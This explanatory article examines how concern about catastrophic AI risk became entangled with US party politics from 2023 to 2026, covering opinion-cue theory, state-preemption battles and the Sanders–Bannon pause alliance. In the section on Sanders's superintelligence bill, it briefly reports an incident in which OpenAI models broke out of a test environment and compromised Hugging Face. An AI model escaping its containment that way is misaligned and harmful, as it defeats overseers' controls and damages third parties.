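# Partisan capture of concern about AI risk, and its effects on the cause

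## What partisan capture means and how it can happen

Partisan capture happens when a party, or a faction within one, comes to define what a cause asks for and whose cause the public thinks it is. Climate change is the best-known example. Concern that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm is a newer cause, and it has faced the same prospect in the United States since 2025. Politicians with very different motives have taken it up, and others have attacked it. Capture can help a cause as well as hurt it, because a party can bring votes and money that the cause's founders would never have found alone.

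Concern about AI risk is the belief that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including a loss of human control over the systems, and that this calls for public action. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the best-known short statement of this concern, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey.

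Concern about AI risk is separate from support for particular safety measures, the rules that would lower the risk. If developers cannot predict what a new system will do, someone should test it before release, and someone other than the developer should audit the work. If small failures are early signs of larger ones, companies should have to report incidents. Making companies liable for damage gives them a reason to take care, and pausing development would allow more time to put the other measures in place. A person can share the concern and reject any of these measures, so a politician who adopts the cause also chooses its policy demands.

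Partisan capture is narrower than politicization, which happens whenever a subject enters political dispute. Advocates of a law on AI testing need some politicization because a legislature has to pass the law, but they do not need the law to be identified with one party. Polarization is a widening gap between the views of the two parties' supporters or legislators. It often accompanies capture, but either can occur alone. One party might make the cause its own while the other ignores it, or voters' views on AI might diverge because they already disagree about regulation. In industry capture, regulated firms come to steer the regulator toward lenient rules, which an AI company can seek through both parties at once.

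Partisan capture resembles what Frymer (2010), in *Uneasy Alliances*, calls "electoral capture". He argues that both American parties court white swing voters by keeping their distance from black voters, whom they then neglect. *Our Democracy Isn't So Democratic for Everyone*, a student essay on the book, quotes his description of black voters who "have no choice but to remain in the party". A cause could be captured in the same way. If one party turned against safety measures altogether, advocates could no longer threaten to take their support elsewhere, and the party that still listened could keep that support while offering them very little.

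There are early signs that AI is becoming a partisan issue. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets of different political leanings differ in how much they cover AI risks and in the stance they take. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examined when AI bills divide the parties, using a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and case studies of bills that became law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It concluded that four things can trigger a split: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls under. Colorado's sponsors won support from both parties for limits on facial recognition by treating it as an issue for schools as well as the police. Arguments about equity in bills on insurance and hiring divided the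 parties. The survey's response rate was only about 2%, and a study of enacted laws misses the bills that partisanship killed. These laws also didn't deal with catastrophic harm. Still, the four triggers seem a reasonable guide to where a testing bill might divide the parties.

### How opinion follows political elites

Few voters will ever read a bill on AI testing. Many rely instead on party cues, signals that a party or its leader supports or opposes something. The cues come from political elites: officeholders, candidates, party officials and the prominent commentators whose statements reach the public. (Some scholars use the word more narrowly. Levendusky (2010) counts only elected officials with some control over policy.)

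The standard account of how cues work is the receive-accept-sample model of John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A person first has to receive a message, meaning she comes across it and understands it, which is more likely the more attention she pays to the issue. She then accepts or rejects it. The handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist arguments that go against their leanings only to the extent that they have the background knowledge to notice the conflict. Often they notice it because of who the source is. Someone who knows that a senator belongs to the other party will discount his views on AI, while someone who has never heard of him may accept them. When a pollster calls, a person has no settled opinion to report, so she samples from the considerations she has accepted, and the recent ones come to mind most easily.

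Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, describes how President Richard Nixon reversed his administration's policy in 1971 and announced wage and price controls in a speech. Commentators across the spectrum applauded. Surveys happened to be under way before and after the speech. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly moved, and the public as a whole moved by about 10 points. Opinion changed most among attentive people whose own leader had announced the policy and who heard almost no objections.

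An invented example shows what happens when elites stop agreeing. Suppose Congress is debating a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release, and each voter starts with one consideration for the law and one against it. Over a year, an attentive voter receives eight messages about the law and an inattentive voter receives two. When a pollster asks whether they support the law, each voter answers based on whichever consideration happens to come to mind, so the chance of a "yes" equals the share of that voter's considerations that favor the law.

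In the first year, the leaders of both parties back the law, so all the messages are favorable and nobody has a reason to reject them. In the second year, the leaders of Party B turn against it, and half the messages are hostile. By then, voters have forgotten the first year's messages. Attentive voters know who is speaking and accept only the four messages from their own side. Inattentive voters receive one message of each kind, do not notice who sent them, and accept both.

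| Voters | Year 1, for : against | Support | Year 2, for : against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, Party A | 9 : 1 | 90% | 5 : 1 | 83% |
| Attentive, Party B | 9 : 1 | 90% | 1 : 5 | 17% |
| Inattentive, Party A | 3 : 1 | 75% | 2 : 2 | 50% |
| Inattentive, Party B | 3 : 1 | 75% | 2 : 2 | 50% |

The gap between attentive voters of the two parties grows from zero to about 67 points, while no gap opens between inattentive voters. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same prediction from the model. Support also falls by 25 points among inattentive Party A voters, even though their leaders never changed their minds. If half of each party is attentive, support in the whole electorate drops from about 83% to 50%.

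*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) plots a 2008 survey of registered voters in which some partisan division appears at every level of political knowledge, even the lowest, though it is strongest among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of the others in that quarter. The two questions have no obvious logical connection. Zaller suspects that people adopt these combinations of views from leaders they trust, but he grants that well-informed people reasoning from their own values could produce the same pattern. Levendusky regards the closer alignment of voters' opinions that follows elite polarization as an improvement in American politics. Once the parties take sides on AI, a voter's opinion on testing may come to depend on whatever made her a Democrat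 or a Republican.

### Why a politician adopts a cause

Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Pollsters usually measure it by asking which party would handle an issue best or do a better job on it (*Three concepts of issue competence*). *Partisan Priorities* (Egan 2013) reports that Americans consistently name Republicans on crime and national security and Democrats on education and the environment. Ownership matters because of salience, which is how much weight voters and politicians give an issue, whichever side they take on it. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* found that in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, candidates stressed different problems and results followed the problems on voters' minds. A party therefore gains when the public worries about an issue it owns, even if nobody changes their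 position on that issue.

Egan found that when parties are in power, they put the issues they own first in lawmaking and spending. But they don't perform better on those issues or hold more popular positions on them, and they tend to be so ideologically rigid about them that they ignore what citizens prefer. A cause owned by one party is therefore likely to get priority from that party, but on terms the party sets.

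Neither party clearly owns AI as an issue. Jacobson and colleagues attribute some of the early compromise in the states to that uncertainty. In *AIPolitics 18*, a newsletter on the politics of 2026, Saunders describes only one pro-AI faction among the Democrats and several fractures in the Republican pro-AI coalition. Ambitious politicians therefore have an opportunity to claim the issue, and several reasons to do so.

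Politicians may take up a cause because they believe in it. They may also want its supporters' votes. In a two-party system nobody wins without a broad coalition, and Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* describes American parties as constantly seeking new groups to absorb. A cause may also help them damage a rival, such as one who has taken money from AI companies. Donors and activists can also press politicians to take up a cause. *A Theory of Political Parties*, a working paper that Zaller co-wrote, argues that organized groups control parties by supplying endorsements, campaign workers and money, above all when parties choose their candidates, because picking a reliable candidate is easier than winning over an independent officeholder later. Some of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give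 to candidates or coordinate with them. Finally, a politician who hopes to lead a faction needs a disagreement with the rest of the party, and a new issue can supply one.

These motives mix, and outsiders can rarely separate them, but they affect how long the support is likely to last. Someone who took up the cause to win votes has a reason to drop it when it no longer wins them, and someone who took it up to hurt an opponent has little reason to compromise with that opponent.

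### What a cause can gain and lose

When a party adopts a cause, it can draw more public attention to it, since a party leader gets more airtime than a computer scientist. Adoption can also bring votes in a legislature, either from one party acting together or from a cross-party coalition, in which politicians from both parties support one measure, often for different reasons. Outside interests may join too. Jacobson and colleagues point to Idaho, where algorithms for judging defendants before trial threatened the cash-bail industry and gave it a motive to support regulation. Adoption can bring money, and it can protect a measure from lobbying, because a company that might persuade a few undecided members has a harder time once their party has publicly committed itself. That protection matters a good deal for preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject,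 because one vote in Congress could undo safety laws in many states.

The most obvious danger is rejection by the other side, as in the second year of the invented example. Dilution, the weakening of a cause's demand as politicians reword it to win votes, is harder to spot because it can look like success. A cross-party coalition can dilute a demand just as a single party can. Jacobson and colleagues found legislators of both parties agreeing on light rules about information and consent, but suspect this was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted the rules because the burden was low and the law implicitly approved the use of AI, while Democrats may have wanted a first step toward something stronger. The agreement came under strain when stronger measures were considered.

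Displacement happens when a more popular, related demand replaces the original one. For example, a politician campaigning on electricity bills could win limits on data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, without changing how AI systems are tested.

The public may also lose trust in the experts. In the state survey, both Democrats and Republicans were willing to listen to academics about the risks of AI, and researchers could lose this bipartisan audience if they come to look like one party's allies. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates should fight over licensing, treaties and the control of computing power, because that is their purpose, but keep quiet about immigration or the Middle East, because every such opinion makes them less credible to people who do not already agree. The essay does not measure this loss of credibility. It also does not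 address the problem that advocates who avoid other subjects cannot make allied politicians do the same.

When a party or faction takes up concern about AI risk, the cause can gain salience, votes, money and protection from lobbying. But the other side may reject the cause, it may be diluted or displaced, and people may come to distrust the experts. The same adoption may well produce both gains and losses.

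### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nobody can observe how a cause would have fared if one side had not adopted it. If Republican support for a testing law falls in the months after a Democratic senator endorses it, the drop may be due to the endorsement, an industry advertising campaign, or a change in what AI systems can do.

Zaller now calls party cues "endogenous", meaning that they already reflect politicians' judgment about what the public is likely to want. His example is President John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show that the public felt so strongly. A politician who endorses AI safety measures shortly before they become popular may have changed public opinion or may only have anticipated the change.

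A change in the polls may not change how people vote. Zaller credits the political scientist Gabriel Lenz with perhaps the most ironclad evidence that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues. But Lenz also found that partisans give these borrowed opinions little weight when they choose candidates. In Zaller's words, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it". A wide gap between Democrats and Republicans in a survey about AI might therefore not lead any legislator to lose a seat. Experiments that show a party's endorsement to one random group and withhold it from another do supply the missing comparison, but most of them record only survey answers, which may have little effect on votes.

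## The fight over blocking state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Neither party had a settled position on AI when Congress first took it up seriously in 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that held the best-known hearings. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them that the government should license the most capable models. In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about catastrophic risk. In September, the two senators published a framework for a law, which Congress never voted on. It called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models and a right to sue companies whose systems cause harm.

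The House set up a task force the following year, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. At the end of 2024 the task force published a 253-page report, which contains 85 recommendations by the count of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that all 24 members had signed on to them. Agreement was fairly easy to reach, since a recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to vote against a donor or a president. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that President Donald Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his second term "really set things back in Congress".

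### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to their party's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It would not have replaced the state laws with federal safety rules. The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the clause into a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill.

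The opponents had little in common. Children's advocacy groups wanted to keep state rules on what young people encounter online. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, Brad Carson warned that the clause could also eliminate transparency requirements and protections for artists. Carson, a former congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safety rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to save her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called the clause a violation of states' rights and admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. Amodei thought a ten-year ban was reckless because AI could change the world fundamentally within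 two years.

Blackburn's vote mattered most. She negotiated a five-year moratorium with Cruz that had exemptions for children and artists, then abandoned it when groups on the left and right told her the exemptions were too weak. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

That count overstates how far senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the clause once he had lost, and NOTUS suggests that the proposal had by then drawn such wide condemnation that Senate Republicans had almost no choice. Senators could also vote against the moratorium for any one of its opponents' reasons without accepting the others, and without saying what rules the states or Congress should adopt. Jacobson and colleagues suspected a "pseudo-consensus" behind some light state laws on AI. The Senate vote looks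 like a larger example, since the moratorium's opponents ranged from people trying to prevent a catastrophe to people trying to protect country singers.

Still, the alliance soon blocked legislation again. A second attempt to preempt state laws, through the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

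### Preemption by executive order, and Republican resistance

After the White House lost in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. The order also called for a federal preemption bill that would leave child-safety laws alone. This exemption addressed one of the broadest objections to the moratorium, but the order did not propose one for state laws on catastrophic risk.

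On March 20, 2026, the White House followed with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, welcomed it, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, the center's director, has argued all along that a president has no authority to erase state laws.

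Pressure on states can work without a court ruling, even if Butler is right about the law. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the act, but no judge had ruled yet. Legislators had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits may only have made them weaken it sooner.

In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill written by a Republican, state representative Doug Fiefia, who used to work in sales at Google. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate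 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This was only one primary, so at most it suggests that defying the White House over AI did not ruin a Republican's chances in that district.

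Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also resisted preemption. He argued in December 2025 that an executive order cannot override state legislation, and he proposed an AI bill of rights for his state that dealt mainly with parents' control over chatbots, the use of people's likenesses and the cost of data centers. Both he and Fiefia were useful to safety advocates as opponents of preemption, but Fiefia's bill would have lowered catastrophic risk, at least a little, while DeSantis's proposal mostly addressed other problems.

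This resistance lasted through the year. In November 2026 the National Governors Association, whose AI council has two Democratic and two Republican leaders, published principles that urged Washington to lead on national security but warned against overriding state laws, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had called the moratorium "morally bankrupt". She said she joined him because of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4 the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with the support of two more members from each party.

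The draft would have put federal duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained one of the most capable models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting on its own without meaningful human oversight. Developers would have had to publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. Licensed outside auditors would have checked their compliance every six months, and each violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million per day. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours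 if it threatened lives.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the center's budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, and state attorneys general would have shared the power to enforce the rules.

California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws, but Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal version would add the power to write detailed rules. Illinois requires audits, but the AI companies choose and pay the auditors, and the law barely specifies who qualifies. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license them, set minimum standards and revoke licenses. In California, xAI complies with the state's transparency law by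 publishing a plan that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such plans. Much would have depended on whether the department wanted to, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

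In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would have stayed in force. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, asked Trahan why she had accepted preemption. She said she would agree to it only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one is "a moratorium". She also presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject. But Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, which might have weakened the bargain.

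### Why safety groups rejected it

Almost every organized group on the left opposed the draft within days. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to any limit on state power over AI. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". ARI's spokesman MacKenzie complained in a statement in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, meaning that states could no longer go further than the federal minimum. Carson argued that for two decades states had stepped in whenever Congress failed to regulate technology, and that the draft would leave them unable to respond to new dangers for three years in a field that changes every few months.

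The wording troubled people who wanted a deal. Some commentators thought the clause would override only the three state laws on catastrophic risk, which the federal rules would replace. Bullock writes that most of the AI safety community would have supported that exchange or stayed neutral, but he thinks a court would probably read the clause more broadly. Its reach is uncertain because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts have no firm precedent to follow. Trahan's own office said the draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Bullock also found gaps in the safety duties. The draft protected employees who reported a serious danger only if the company had broken the law, and it did not clearly require a developer to act when an auditor found its precautions inadequate.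 He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written".

Bullock's objections were about how well the bill would reduce catastrophic risk, while ARI's advertisements focused on civil rights and chatbots. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* announced them on the Monday before the draft came out, after Trahan had said publicly that she was working on preemption. Keller's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a hostile column from a Massachusetts political newsletter, describes two spots backed by a six-figure sum. One moves from footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations to the charge that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan "is taking their side". The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a boy's suicide and a school shooting.

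The harms in these ads come mostly from products in use, which the draft left to the states. Carson conceded in a newspaper article that the draft preserved many state rules on AI after its release. The ads still had some basis, because a law on how a company trains a chatbot to answer a suicidal teenager might count as regulating development. In a letter that a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organized with ARI, 203 state legislators predicted that the tech industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. But a viewer who knew only the ads would not have learned that the draft contained any federal rules on catastrophic risk. This displacement is odd because a safety group itself put chatbots and civil rights in the place of catastrophic risk.

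### A bad bargain refused, or a safety gain lost

In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht, an AI policy writer who liked the draft, thinks advocates gave up a real safety gain to keep their allies. In his account, they made two bets. The first was that public concern would grow, so any later deal would be better than this one. The second was the alliance they had joined to beat the moratorium, with unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for rules on catastrophic risk alone. Leicht thinks neither bet was unreasonable. But he worries about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or labor, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

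He concedes that the draft was probably never going to pass, which weakens the claim that the campaign prevented a safety law. Opposition also extended beyond the left. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Leicht also wonders how many co-sponsors the attacks scared off. When Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill on July 23, all four of their original supporters were still on it, but nobody new had joined, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The record would not show whether other members stayed away for fear of an ad.

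The defenders of the refusal can point to what happened to the text:

| Version | State laws it would override | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | None |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only those less protective than the federal rules | Full text unpublished in late November |

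The July bill came much closer to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had wanted, and several former critics changed their minds. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors rewrote the clause after hearing from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft while offering to help fix it and now supports the bill. Trahan has an obvious reason to credit a polite critic rather than the one that advertised against her, so her office's account doesn't show which kind of pressure worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) moved only part of the way. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but objected that state laws would lapse at once while the federal audit system would take years to build. He also disliked the loss of the time limit. These objections concern safety and are much closer to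 Bullock's than to anything in the ads.

On this evidence, refusing the June draft looks like the better decision. The safety duties survived, and within seven weeks keeping them meant giving up fewer state laws. Leicht's concern about coalition discipline has some force against how ARI fought, but less against its decision to refuse, which a specialist focused on catastrophic risk reached independently. This judgment would change if Congress passed nothing for years, because it might then have been better to get even a flawed federal audit system early.

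The change in November owes more to the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 19, Trahan published her outline, which would let stricter state laws survive. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, had already said he would reject a federal ceiling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

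None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The sponsors had split the June draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee cleared the ones sent to it, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. In late November, Obernolte still said that Congress could finish the package before the end of the year.

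The parties were still cooperating on AI safety. Lieu had a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Moran also co-chaired a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. But each change to the preemption bill that satisfied safety groups and Democrats made it harder for its Republican author to support. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so even a united party would need four Republican votes and Trump's signature.

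## Sanders, Bannon and the alliance for a pause

The bills that Trahan and Obernolte negotiated would have let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they managed the risks. From late 2025, a looser alliance asked the government to halt the most advanced work, at least temporarily. Its two best-known members are Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene share many of their fears but have asked for less.

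### What each of them fears and wants

Sanders argued at first mostly about work and wealth. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports a television interview from December 2025 in which he called AI "the most consequential technology in the history of humanity" and asked what billionaires such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would do "when people have no jobs". He had also told Gizmodo in July 2025 that serious experts feared people would be unable to control the technology. But his first large demand was a moratorium on new data centers, and in March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill for one. The bill would stop construction until Congress passed safety rules and protections for workers, consumers and the environment. This would probably slow the training of larger models, but it would not require companies to test the models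 they could already build.

By September 2026, Sanders had put catastrophic risk first. On September 3, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human ability. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists the incidents his office cited as reasons for the bill, including one in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the sponsors published the text on September 23, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" in a press release that the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted.

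The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and the government could force a company to dissolve. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. If the department read "deceive humans" broadly, it might apply the ban to chatbots already on sale.

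Bannon's fears are partly religious. "We are summoning the demon," he said in a December 2025 interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). He also called AI "the central issue of our time", and for him the basic question was whether tech executives or the American people control the country. In January 2026 he told his listeners that AI must be "stopped, slowed down and put in the control of humans", according to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*. He also warns about jobs, and elDiarioAR's *La IA desata una guerra civil en el mundo MAGA* reports that he cites an estimate that AI could eliminate or redesign 27 million of them within three years.

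When Bannon talks about control, he often means that a few executives might rule everyone else. Safety researchers worry mainly that nobody, including the executives, will be able to control the systems. These problems need different remedies. Breaking up a company would reduce its owner's power without making its models any safer, and a company whose models passed every safety test could still have more power than Bannon thinks anyone should.

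Hawley emphasizes somewhat different concerns in his speeches and his bills. In September 2025 he told a conference of nationalist conservatives that transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to surpass human limits, was incompatible with American ideals. The same month, he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release for dangers including loss of control. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. In October the two senators proposed banning minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Of the four politicians and commentators, Hawley has probably proposed the measure closest to what safety researchers ask for, though he talks to his audiences more about transhumanism and children.

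Greene mostly wanted to keep states free to act. In June 2025 she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that restricting the states could be dangerous. In July she criticized Trump's AI policy over mass job losses, water supplies and states' rights. She left Congress in January 2026 without proposing a detailed safety program.

### From a joint statement to an "America First" platform

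The alliance first appeared in public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on AI risk for more than a decade, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories including Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to a Democratic president. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who backed Trump early, also signed. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* took Bannon's signature as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right. The statement named no law, agency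 or treaty, so people could sign it for very different reasons.

In March 2026 the institute followed it with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles. Its endorsers include actors' and teachers' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. Judging by this record, a safety organization recruited much of the alliance, whereas people usually think of capture as a politician taking over a cause.

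The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a March 2026 meeting of the advocacy group Humans First in a New York church hall, where members tried to set party politics aside. Joe Allen, a longtime *War Room* contributor, represented the right. One of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran. elDiarioAR, however, says Bannon influenced the movement from the beginning. If the Examiner is right, this was partisan capture on a small scale.

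On May 15, the rebranded group sent Trump an open letter with more than 60 signatures, including Bannon's, asking him to order mandatory testing of the most powerful AI models and to require government approval before release. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the group warned of AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and compared the controls it wanted to those on nuclear material and aircraft. It also appealed to resentment of the industry. A passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* attacks "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. This language may have helped the group collect signatures from pastors and local activists, and in this case it did not weaken the safety demands.

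The demand went further than the administration would go. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* reports that officials who favored testing had not supported government approval. In June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October, which included export controls and visa restrictions. Some safety advocates also support export controls on AI chips because the controls limit who can train the largest models, but visa restrictions have no clear connection to whether a model is safe.

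### The summit of September 15, 2026

The Future of Life Institute brought Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people came, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists Blackburn, Casar, a Catholic archbishop and several union leaders among the speakers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears, was also on the program.

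Many of the other speakers had causes of their own. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from AI and social media. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation. She cited an agreement with Microsoft on students' data as an example of progress. Both aims are worthwhile, but neither requires a pause in AI development.

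Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and belonged to neither side. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing" in the same speech. Sanders also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

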